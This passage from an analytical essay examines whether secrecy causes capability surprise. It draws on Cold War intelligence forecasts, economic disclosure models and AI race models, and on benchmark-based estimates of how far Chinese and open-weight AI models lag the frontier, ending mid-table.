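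Soviet secrecy therefore helped to produce an overestimate. Khrushchev could bluff only because outsiders could not check his claims, and the forecasts improved sharply once they could. But ignorance alone does not explain why the forecasts were too high rather than too low. Garthoff attributes that to a habit of leaning towards the worst plausible case, in the belief that it was better to waste money on an overestimate than to risk disaster with an underestimate.

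The columnist Joseph Alsop, who claimed to have invented the phrase "missile gap", still defended that view in 1974. He said about 30% of the intelligence community feared a gap in October 1960, and argued that doing nothing was therefore like taking a 30% chance of national destruction. But the share of analysts who believe something is not the probability that it is true. Even if it were, Alsop's argument would justify paying for protection against an unlikely threat, not reporting the threat as the most likely outcome.

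### Iraq in 1991 and 2003

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Western governments knew that Iraq wanted nuclear weapons and was buying parts for centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. After the war, United Nations inspectors found a much larger programme. Iraq had also been building calutrons, which separate uranium isotopes with large electromagnets. The United States had used calutrons for its first bomb and then dropped them as inefficient, so few analysts expected anyone else to choose them. Without the war, Iraq might have had a weapon within a few years.

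Iraq continued to mislead the inspectors. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed undeclared chemical and biological weapons without keeping proper records, so it could not later prove they were gone. Until 1995 it denied having had an offensive biological programme, and it handed over many more documents only after Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, defected that August. When the inspectors left in December 1998, foreign governments lost their best source of information.

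In October 2002 most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade. They based this partly on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, but specialists at the Department of Energy thought, correctly, that they were for ordinary rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed that the programme had restarted. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion of March 2003, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear effort in 1991 and had not resumed it.

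The first error contributed to the second. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that the discoveries of 1991 had shaken analysts, who were determined not to underestimate Iraq again. The analysts began by assuming that Iraq was hiding weapons, and treated the lack of evidence as a sign of skilful concealment.

Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that a secret programme exists, and inspectors then find nothing. If the analyst believes a real programme would escape inspectors 90% of the time, their confidence should fall only to 78%. If a real programme would escape just 30% of the time, it should fall to 55%. In March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that three months of inspections had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq. Analysts who had learned from 1991 how well Iraq could hide things had reason to discount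 that report, but they discounted it too much.

Secrecy made both errors possible. Iraq concealed a weapons programme in the 1980s and later left doubt about weapons it no longer had. According to the Iraq Survey Group, it left that doubt partly to deter Iran.

### Why Sputnik shocked the public

The Soviet Union did not hide its plan to launch a satellite. In 1955 both superpowers announced that they would launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a research programme running from July 1957 to December 1958. Soviet scientists discussed the project at conferences abroad, and in the summer of 1957 one of them told the Soviet press that a launch would come "in the next few months".

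American analysts also expected a Soviet satellite. Ryan and Keeley (2017), in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, traced the warnings through the CIA's files. In December 1955 the agencies estimated that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958. In March 1957 they wrote that the Soviets could do so that year and would probably make a major effort to be first.

In July 1957 the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, told the Defense Department that the evidence was too thin to give a probability for a Soviet satellite launch at any particular time. In a 1958 review, the CIA acknowledged that analysts had said the Soviets could launch a satellite in 1957 but had not predicted that they would.

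Ryan and Keeley were writing in the journal of the CIA, which has an interest in rebutting the charge of failure, but the dated documents support their account of the satellite. The forecasts for the missile that launched it were less accurate. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter pointed out that earlier in 1957 the US government had secretly discovered that it had underestimated how soon the Soviets could test an ICBM. Sputnik, he wrote, merely underlined that error in public.

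Few Americans had heard the warnings, which the CIA gave to the president, his advisers and a few senior members of Congress. President Eisenhower did not think being first mattered much, although CIA officials and the National Security Council had pointed out how much prestige was at stake. In 1955 his administration had chosen a satellite rocket that would not be ready before 1958 over one proposed by the Army that could have flown a year earlier.

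After the Sputnik launch, Eisenhower did not disclose the U-2 photographs that suggested the Soviets were not far ahead in missiles, and he rejected Dulles's advice to reveal that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites. His science adviser, James Killian, later wrote that the public's alarm was greater because people also did not know how much was under way in their own country. Much of the secrecy that contributed to the shock was therefore American.

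Even when analysts are right, an event can surprise voters, legislators or a president because the warning never reached them or they gave it little weight. Herbert Scoville, who had run the CIA's scientific intelligence, told trainees in 1961 that on Sputnik "we guessed right, but still did not succeed". Better spying would not have prevented the public's shock over Sputnik. Specialists may likewise have expected an AI release that surprises everyone else.

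People may also forget a warning they received. In *U.S. Intelligence Estimates of the Soviet Collapse*, Berkowitz observes that many officials who read intelligence on the Soviet Union's decline still believe nobody warned them, though the documents show otherwise. An official's memory of being surprised is therefore weak evidence that the analysts were surprised.

### What the famous cases leave out

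Historians write about Sputnik, the missile gap and Iraq because something went wrong or seemed to, so these cases are a poor guide to the effect of secrecy. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 military programmes are secret, and that 5% of the secret programmes and 5% of the open ones surprise a rival. There would be 50 surprises, 45 of them from secret programmes. Anyone who studied only the surprises would find secrecy in 90% of them, even though it had made no difference.

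Correct estimates rarely become famous. A later American estimate, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, put the number of Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1964 at 205 to 235. Garthoff gives the actual number as 209.

Many errors never become public issues. Garthoff lists several in estimates of Soviet forces in the 1950s. The agencies underestimated military spending, medium bombers, uranium supplies and, early in the decade, troop numbers. They overestimated submarines, aircraft carriers, all-weather fighters and, late in the decade, troop numbers. They were studying the same closed country throughout, and they underestimated about as often as they overestimated. The famous "bomber gap" was a larger overestimate. The agencies projected 700 to 800 Soviet heavy bombers, but the Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus about 50 configured as tankers.

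Even a complete set of estimates would be hard to score. Abbot Smith, a senior CIA estimator, admitted in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* that trainees always asked for the estimates' score and usually got a "vague and unconvincing" answer. A statement that a rival *could* do something by a certain year is almost impossible to mark wrong. Numerical forecasts with dates are much easier to check.

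### Fifty-one forecasts checked against the outcome

Many critics of American defence policy held that the United States habitually exaggerated Soviet forces and then built weapons to match the exaggeration. Wohlstetter tested this by collecting the long-term forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers in the secretary of defense's annual statements to Congress from 1962 onwards, and comparing the 51 that had come due by mid-1972 with what the Soviets had deployed. He excluded short-term forecasts that mainly concerned launchers already under construction.

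Most forecasts gave a low and a high figure. The low figure never exceeded the outcome, the midpoint did twice, and the high figure did nine times.

| Soviet weapon | Number of forecasts | Midpoints above the outcome | Average midpoint as a share of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 11 | 0 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 1 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 77% |

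These figures make the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because they include weapons that already existed when the forecast was made. On average, the Soviets added three times as many ICBM launchers and twice as many submarine-launched missiles as the midpoint forecast for additions.

Lack of information about existing forces does not explain the error. Wohlstetter found no sign that the forecasters learned from their mistakes, even though satellites were improving throughout the period. The midpoints of their forecasts averaged within 3% of the outcome for launchers that the Soviets had already started to build. The forecasters erred on launchers that the Soviets had not yet started, and may not yet have decided to build.

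Wohlstetter thought embarrassment over the missile gap had pushed officials from overestimating Soviet missile forces to underestimating them. Many Americans also believed a few hundred missiles were enough to deter an attack, and assumed Soviet leaders agreed. When Soviet construction paused, perhaps because of bad weather or a switch to a new missile model, these Americans took the pause as a sign that the build-up was ending. The Wilson Center also reports that officials came to see the mid-1960s estimates as problematic, partly because the Soviet arsenal grew unexpectedly.

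The replies appeared with the second half of the study, *Rivals, but No "Race"* (Wohlstetter, 1974). Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone called the theory of "invariable" overestimation a straw man, since serious analysts knew that estimates erred in both directions. In their account, Americans were slow to believe that the Soviets could make a technical advance, then too quick to assume that they would mass-produce it, and then surprised at how long production went on. They thought Wohlstetter had singled out the last stage.

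Halperin and Stone also objected that the study counted missiles and bombers but ignored their quality. In the same years, the Pentagon had expected the Soviets to make their missiles more accurate and fit them with several separately aimed warheads sooner than they did. It had also predicted Chinese ICBMs too early.

Paul Nitze, a former Pentagon official who largely agreed with Wohlstetter, recalled another overestimate, a forecast of about 2,000 long-range Soviet interceptors for shooting down missiles and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. By 1974 the Soviets had deployed fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones. But the forecast may have been wrong partly because the United States acted on it. The United States equipped its missiles with multiple warheads partly to overcome the expected defences, and Nitze thought this had persuaded the Soviets not to build them.

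The best-known reply, by the former defence official Paul C. Warnke, did not dispute the numbers. He rejected the premise that numerical superiority was worth seeking, as his grandson explains in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (Warnke, 2019).

The objection about selection is the most damaging. Wohlstetter's method is better than a collection of famous failures because it includes every forecast of a defined type, whether or not it surprised anyone. But the type was narrow, and the series began in 1962, just after the missile gap. The 51 forecasts were also not independent tests, because they covered four kinds of weapon in overlapping years, and a single unexpected Soviet build-up could make many of them wrong at once. The study refutes the claim that Americans always overestimated Soviet forces, but it does not establish that they usually underestimated them. It also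 cannot measure the effect of secrecy, because it had no comparison group of open countries.

### Which way secrecy pushes an estimate

On this evidence, secrecy widens the error in both directions, and other factors determine whether a particular estimate is too high or too low. The clearest support comes from the months when satellites reduced Soviet secrecy. In August 1960 the agencies' forecasts for mid-1963 ranged from 200 to 700 Soviet ICBM launchers. Thirteen months later most of the agencies agreed on 75 to 125, and the actual number was 91. This is only one case, and forecasting over a shorter period is easier, but the agencies attributed the change to new information in their new estimate.

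Whether analysts overestimate or underestimate a rival depends partly on what they use to fill gaps in the evidence. When estimating how soon the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb, they relied on supposed shortages and a low opinion of Soviet industry. Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected the bomb to take 20 years, according to Houghton (2014) in *(W)Archives*. In the missile gap estimates, analysts relied on what they thought an ambitious enemy would want.

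Analysts' previous mistakes also influence their estimates. They overestimated Soviet missiles after Sputnik, underestimated them after the missile gap, and overestimated Iraq after 1991. Wohlstetter warned in 1974 against a return to exaggeration. By the end of the decade, American politicians were debating a "window of vulnerability" to Soviet missiles, a fear that *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) treats as another false alarm.

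A government that controls what outsiders see can also hide a strength, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons, or make a weakness look like a strength, as Khrushchev did with missiles. A company seeking investors or hoping to discourage competitors could have similar reasons to exaggerate.

Wider errors make capability surprise more likely even if estimates are right on average. Suppose an analyst's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 50 missiles. The estimate will be more than 100 missiles too low about 2% of the time. If secrecy doubles the standard deviation to 100, underestimates that large occur about 16% of the time, and so do overestimates that large. A cautious analyst could add 100 missiles to every estimate, which would bring the chance of a large underestimate back to about 2%, but half of the estimates would then be more than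 100 missiles too high.

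## Formal models of when developers conceal or reveal

Governments and companies choose what to hide, and an observer who understands how they choose can learn something even from their silence. Economists and political scientists have modeled this choice mathematically. Their models are much simpler than any real rivalry, but we can use them to see which assumptions lead to surprise.

### Why silence can give a secret away

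In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed sellers who know how good their products are and can prove it at no cost. Buyers should assume that a seller who offers no proof has the worst product, so every seller with a better one has a reason to offer proof. The same argument applies to an AI developer that wants investors, customers or rivals to think highly of its models.

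Suppose that developers' capabilities range evenly from 0 to 10, and that observers know the range but not where any one developer falls. If only developers at 9 or above published their results, the silent ones would average 4.5, and observers would put each of them there. Every developer above 4.5 would then gain by publishing. Once they had, the silent ones would average 2.25, and developers above 2.25 would want to publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until every developer above 0 has published and no hidden capability remains to surprise observers. Kevin Smith works through the same steps with grade averages in his Stanford lecture *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, and proves that no other outcome is stable.

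Unravelling stops early if revealing has a cost, for example because rivals can copy a capability or prepare for it once they know about it. In models that Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia developed in the early 1980s, a firm reveals only if the better impression is worth the cost. If *T* is the lowest capability worth revealing and *c* is the cost, then on the 0–10 scale:

*T − c = T/2*

The left side is what a developer at *T* gets by revealing, and the right side is the average capability of the silent developers below *T*. With a cost of 2, *T* is 4, so developers below 4 stay silent and observers estimate each one's capability at 2. With a cost of 5 or more, no developer reveals.

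Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers keep quiet even when disclosure would do their firm no harm. One answer is that outsiders may not know whether a manager has any news to give. In the same way, an AI developer may not have tested its latest model, or may have no results that outsiders would trust. If *p* is the share of developers with nothing they can prove, the threshold in Smith's version of the model solves:

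*p(5 − T) = (1 − p)T²/20*

If *p* is one half, *T* is about 4.1. Developers that can prove only a capability below 4.1 stay silent. Observers cannot distinguish them from developers with no proof, so they estimate every silent developer's capability at 4.1. Every developer that withholds proof is therefore weaker than observers estimate, and any silent developer that turns out to be stronger had no proof to show.

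Neither model produces the pattern that would most worry a rival, in which the strongest developers hide their capabilities while middling ones publish theirs. That pattern requires that revealing a high capability harm the developer more than revealing a modest one. Smith notes that news of technical progress can discourage competitors, which is a reason to publish it, whereas news that a market is profitable can attract them. In a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer, good news may lead another party to act against the firm, and the firm sometimes discloses only moderate results.

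A small change to the 0–10 example has the same effect. Suppose that revealing a capability above 8 provokes a response that leaves the developer 6 points worse off, while revealing anything lower carries no penalty. Developers between 4.3 and 8 publish, and the rest stay silent. Observers who reason correctly estimate each silent developer's capability at 4.3, the average for the group, but nearly a third of the silent developers are above 8.

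| Assumption | Developers that stay silent | Observers' estimate of them | Largest possible underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing is free and credible | Only those at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Revealing costs 2 | Those below 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Half of developers have nothing they can prove | That half, and others below 4.1 | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| Revealing a capability above 8 costs 6 | Those below 4.3 or above 8 | 4.3 | 5.7 |

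Observers in these models reason correctly, and their estimates are right on average, but they can still be badly wrong about a particular developer. In the last case, an analyst would do better to report two possibilities, that the silent developer is weak or that it is very strong, than to report a single average.

The models also assume that a developer can prove exactly how capable it is. In practice, a demonstration proves only a minimum, because the developer may have something better in reserve. This makes little difference to a developer that wants to look strong, but one that wants to look weak, or really is weak, cannot prove its weakness by showing a poor AI system, just as Iraq could not prove that it had destroyed its weapons.

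Real people draw weaker conclusions from silence than the theory predicts. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had volunteers play a simple disclosure game. Players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback. This error leads receivers to overestimate silent players, so it causes disappointment more than capability surprise. Smith points out that company managers disclose bad news more often than these models can explain, perhaps because they fear lawsuits or want a reputation for candour.

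### Military secrets that stop working once known

Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call a military capability clandestine if it may stop working once the enemy learns of it. A way of disabling missiles through a flaw in their electronics is clandestine because the enemy can fix the flaw, whereas a new tank still works if the enemy has heard of it. The paper's title refers to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine to deter an American attack but has not yet told anyone about it. A clandestine capability likewise deters nobody while it stays hidden, but a rival may not believe a bare claim to have it, and a demonstration may help the rival defeat it.

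Earlier scholars mostly concluded that states have little reason to reveal such capabilities. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that revealing them can benefit a state in a long peacetime rivalry, depending on how unique the capability is and how well the rival is likely to respond. Uniqueness matters because a state loses less by exposing a capability it can replace. They conclude that states should reveal replaceable capabilities to rivals that are slow to adapt, and conceal irreplaceable ones that a rival could easily counter.

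Their main case is the American effort to find Soviet missile submarines. During the 1960s the United States tracked these submarines very successfully but kept this secret, fearing that the Soviets would take countermeasures such as making the boats quieter. A spy ring gave the secret away, the Soviets did take countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover some of its tracking ability. The leak helped bring about the quieting of Soviet submarines, which is the only surprise that the Defense Science Board attributed to something that went undetected.

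The United States made the opposite choice in 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner. The Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air-defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. Green and Long suggest the decision was easy because the method of interception was not unique and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

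In *Correspondence: Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*, Allison and Herzog (2020) responded to Green and Long's article by warning that technology could spread, and Green and Long replied in the same exchange. A capability that is hard to counter may still be easy to copy once others know it works, so disclosure is not necessarily safe even if a rival cannot defend itself. States other than the main rival may also copy the capability.

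Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, objects that a state need not choose between concealing and revealing, because it can show what a weapon does and hide how it works. Green and Long suggested something similar in 2017, citing American stealth aircraft. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that stealth worked while apparently feeding them false information about the technology. As late as 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could defeat stealth. AI developers do something comparable when they sell access to a model but withhold its weights and training methods.

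Holmes adds that total secrecy has a military drawback, because forces that never practise with a weapon in realistic conditions may use it badly. Appearances can also make a force seem stronger or weaker than it is. During the Cold War, Soviet warships looked formidable because they carried their missiles and guns on deck, while American ships with better technology kept their missiles out of sight below.

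Concealment can also make a rival overconfident. Mahnken warns in *Selective Disclosure* that competitors who discount classified American weapons may misjudge their chances in battle and be more willing to use force. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, bases a model of disclosure during a crisis on the same danger.

In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (2024), by Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, an aggressor and a defender confront each other without knowing each other's full strength or resolve. Each can reveal a secret weapon, keep it hidden or bluff, and both would rather avoid the cost of a war. Jensen and colleagues identify three situations in which revealing makes sense:

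- A much stronger state can reveal a weapon instead of moving forces, so that its rival sees the real gap and backs down.
- When the two are evenly matched and one is gambling, the other can reveal a weapon to show how risky the gamble is.
- A state whose forces have performed badly in another war can reveal a weapon to repair its reputation.

Based on the third situation, Jensen and colleagues expected that Russia, after its setbacks in Ukraine, would show off new weapons more than the United States would. This situation also implies that observers should be wary of a burst of disclosures, since a state may be revealing more because it has become weaker. In all three situations, the rival has to notice the weapon and believe in it. Jensen and colleagues illustrate the model mainly with imagined crises over Taiwan and the South China Sea, and these examples cannot show how often governments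 act this way.

### Races in which knowledge can raise the risk

Models of AI races show that knowing rivals' capabilities does not always make everyone safer, even if underestimating a rival can lead to war. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *x* between 0 and *µ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *x − s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

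A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues worked out how much safety teams would choose if each did the best it could given the others' choices. All three results have an upper limit of 1:

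- If no team knows any capability, even its own, every team chooses *s = µ/(en)*.
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s = x/(en − e + 1)*, so weaker teams take more risks.
- If every team knows every capability, the leader chooses *s = Δ/e*, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team.

The table applies their formulas for the risk of disaster to a race between two teams.

| Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (*µ*) | No capabilities known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
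|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Letting teams learn their rivals' capabilities as well as their own raises the risk in two rows and lowers it in one. When each team knows only its own capability, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which means every other team must be weak too. When all capabilities are public, even a strong leader takes risks if the second team is close behind, and when skill matters a great deal, a close race is more likely than one in which every team is weak. Adding teams usually raises the risk. With five teams instead of two in the second row, the risk is 60% even when no team knows any capabilities.

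In this model the team with the highest score always wins, which is a strong assumption for research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, relaxed it. Their players are two states, with the same choice between safety and speed and nearly the same payoffs, but luck also affects who wins. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety level, state *i* beats state *j* with probability:

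*e^(mk_i) / (e^(mk_i) + e^(mk_j))*

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and a 95% chance when *m* is 6. As *m* grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

When capabilities are public knowledge, states that discover a wide gap between them compete less, but states that discover they are close cut back on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the second effect outweighs the first only when leads are highly decisive. In the case they plotted, public knowledge was safer than private knowledge when *m*, the decisiveness of a lead, was below about 6, and more dangerous above it. Complete ignorance was never more dangerous than private knowledge. They expect *m* to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will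 work, and to rise as the remaining steps become clear. If so, openness about capabilities could help early in a race and do harm near the end.

Some of their historical examples fit better than others. South Africa developed nuclear weapons in secret from 1971 and had its first by 1979, and its rivals did not race against a program they could not see. Sputnik is their example of a public event that set off a race between close competitors, although it surprised the American public more than American intelligence. In the missile gap, fear of being behind led the United States to build missiles quickly, which is evidence about speed and spending but does not show that anyone accepted a higher risk of disaster.

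Neither race model can test whether secrecy causes surprise. Each player knows either its rival's exact capability or the true range it could fall in. No player misjudges that range, as American analysts did with Soviet uranium, or chooses whether to disclose its own capability. The models describe what happens after players learn something. They don't rule out that secrecy makes surprise more likely while making disaster less likely.

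### Openness helps observers and followers

Disclosing how capable a model is has different effects from disclosing how to build one. Bostrom argued in 2017 that openness about capabilities and expected progress would help outsiders prepare and let a government see when it might need to step in. He acknowledged that such openness could also intensify a race, as *Racing to the Precipice* had found.

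Publishing science and source code would bring competitors closer together. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them can work near the frontier. Bostrom was mainly concerned about how this would affect safety. If a leader needed six months to add controls to a finished system, it could take that time only if all its less careful rivals were more than six months behind.

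Closer competition also makes followers harder to predict. Suppose a follower has been improving by 10 points a year on some index, and the leader's published methods raise that to 20. After six months, an observer who projects the old pace will underestimate the follower by 5 points, even though nobody has hidden anything. Some followers have used published work to surprise those ahead of them.

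Openness can also increase the number of developers who might cause a surprise. Bostrom sketched a model, which he called too simple to be realistic, in which building an AI takes several key ideas and each researcher finds them at random. If a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding any one idea within a certain time, a group of ten has a 65% chance. If the AI needs three ideas and everyone works in secret, the lone researcher has a 0.1% chance of success and the group about 28%. If others have already published two of the ideas, the chances rise to 10% and 65%. The group is still more likely to succeed, but an observer can no longer safely ignore the lone researcher.

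This applies only where ideas are the bottleneck. If computing power limits developers instead, Bostrom expected openness to favour those who already have money and hardware, who are easier to identify in advance.

### The premises of the claim that secrecy causes surprise

Closed development causes capability surprise only if developers hide more capability than observers expect. The formal models of disclosure allow for this but do not make it the normal case. Developers may show their best work to attract customers or hold it back to prevent copying. Determining which motive prevails, and for how long, requires records of when AI models existed and when outsiders learned of them.

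Secrecy leads observers to underestimate rivals on average only if observers also fail to correct for what they cannot see. Occasional large surprises can happen even when observers make this correction, as the example with hidden developers above 8 shows. Past forecasts can show whether people who follow AI make the correction, and how accurate they are when nothing is hidden.

In the disclosure models, an observer sees only what a developer chooses to reveal. Real observers can also count chips, read job advertisements and hear from former employees. Secrecy causes less surprise if this evidence is good, but the models give no way to judge its quality.

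A hidden lead also has to last long enough to matter. The basic disclosure models cover a single decision, after which nothing changes. But AI keeps advancing, so a secret AI system may be ordinary by the time others learn of it, as GCHQ's cipher was. How long hidden leads in AI last has to be measured.

Finally, closed development has to produce more surprise than open development would. Bostrom's argument does not settle whether it does, because that depends on how quickly followers can turn published methods into working systems.

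## Measuring rivals from the benchmark scores of released models

Several organisations test rivals' released models to estimate the lag, in months, between the leader reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it. They usually compare Chinese developers with American ones, or open-weight models with closed ones. The two comparisons overlap heavily, because Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models.

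### From right answers to a capability score

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, tests AI models. In May 2026 it published an evaluation that placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026).

The calculation rests on item response theory (IRT), a method from the study of exams. If one student gets 70% on an easy paper and another gets 60% on a hard one, the marks alone don't show who is better. IRT estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together, from the full record of who answered what correctly. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. It uses the simplest version, in which each task has only one parameter, its difficulty:

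*p = σ(θ − δ)*

Here *p* is the chance that a model solves a task, *θ* is the model's capability and *δ* is the task's difficulty. The logistic function, *σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))*, turns any number into a probability. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it.

CAISI then finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded results, which in May came from 35 models and 16 benchmarks. It weighted five subject areas equally, so that an area with many benchmarks would not dominate: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It also weighted the benchmarks within each area equally.

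CAISI reports capability on a scale where 400 points mean a tenfold difference in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out of the comparison, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the 460 points between them:

*odds ratio = 10^(460/400) ≈ 14*

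GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, and about 61% of the time on a task that DeepSeek solves 10% of the time.

This formula describes single tasks, and it fails for the average score on a benchmark whose tasks differ in difficulty. If DeepSeek had a 90% chance of solving each task in half of a benchmark and a 10% chance on each of the rest, it would average 50%. GPT-5.5, with odds 14 times higher on every task, would have a 99% chance on each task in the first half and 61% in the second, for an average of 80%. The odds for those two averages differ only fourfold, because GPT-5.5 has little room to improve on DeepSeek's score on the easy tasks.

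CAISI's own results also show smaller differences in the averages. On its hacking benchmark, DeepSeek scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were five times as high. On FrontierScience, a set of hard science questions, DeepSeek scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%, so GPT-5.5's odds were only 1.3 times as high. Questions of mixed difficulty could account for some of this variation, but the formula also assumes that GPT-5.5 has the same lead in every subject, which is unlikely.

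### How the Epoch Capabilities Index differs

The ECI also uses IRT, but it works with each model's overall score on a benchmark and not with its answers to single questions. As scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains, Epoch AI estimates two numbers for each benchmark. One is its difficulty, the capability a model needs to score 50%. The other is its slope, which measures how quickly scores rise as capability rises. In symbols, with capability *C*, difficulty *D* and slope *a*:

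*expected score = σ(a × (C − D))*

The slope helps with the problem of averages. A benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard tasks gets a shallow slope, since even a large gain in capability raises its average score only a little, while one whose tasks are all of similar difficulty gets a steep slope.

Epoch AI can also include benchmarks that only some models have taken, so its index can cover several years of tests that developers and researchers no longer use. Epoch sets the scale by fixing two models' scores, and it lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Nobody weights the benchmarks by hand, but the index still depends on which tests people have chosen to build and run. CAISI has fewer benchmarks but runs them itself, under its own limits on computing.

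Anthropic has adapted the method behind Epoch's index for internal use, adding many benchmarks of its own, and hugobowne warns in *Epoch AI* that the results are not directly comparable with Epoch's public scores. An observer who interpreted an Anthropic score on Epoch's public scale would misjudge the model.

### From a score to a number of months

The simplest way to calculate a lag is to find the leading side's first model that scored at least as high as the follower's, and count the months between their release dates. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5, released in August 2025.

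The estimated lag can depend on a very small difference in score. In a table that Epoch AI published in May 2026, GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores 149.94. The first closed model to match it was GPT-5, which scores 150 and came out exactly eight months earlier. If GLM-5.1 had scored one point more, the first match would have been Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out less than five months before GLM-5.1. Epoch's uncertainty interval for GLM-5.1 runs from about 148 to 157, so a one-point difference is well within the error.

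The alternative is to draw a trend line through each side's record-setting models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. This smooths out the jumps, but a new model that breaks the trend hardly moves the line. The blogger scaling01 applied both methods to Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026. Matching it to the nearest American models on the ECI gave a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, and comparing the trend lines gave 6.1 months.

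Both figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. A defender who wants to know when an open-weight model will match today's best hacking skills needs the forward-looking lag, which is a forecast. scaling01 used the trend in Chinese models to forecast that they would take about 11 months (90% interval 8.7 to 14.4) to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected users in April 2026.

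Converting a gap in points to months requires the leader's rate of progress. If the leader gains 14 ECI points a year, a seven-point gap is a six-month lag. If both sides doubled their speed and the lag stayed at six months, the gap would grow to 14 points. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi estimated that the model was at least four months behind, and probably six. He thought the lag had shrunk in months, but that the field was now making more progress each month.

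A jump in the leader's score can also make the gap large in points but short in months. Epoch's May estimate put open-weight models an average of four months and eight points behind closed ones. Epoch compared those eight points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. If a leader jumps from 150 to 158 in January and the follower reaches 151 in May, the follower is then seven points behind, even though only four months have passed since the leader first scored above 151.

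### Estimates from October 2025 to October 2026

CAISI used the same method on the next Chinese model it assessed and estimated a shorter lag. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched the model to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall capability and to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran its own hacking tests on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public analysis of the question.

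Other estimates use different measures. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, fitted curves to METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists general estimates and narrower ones, including one based on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

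| Date | Source | What it compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, overall | 3 |
| Data to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023, overall | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
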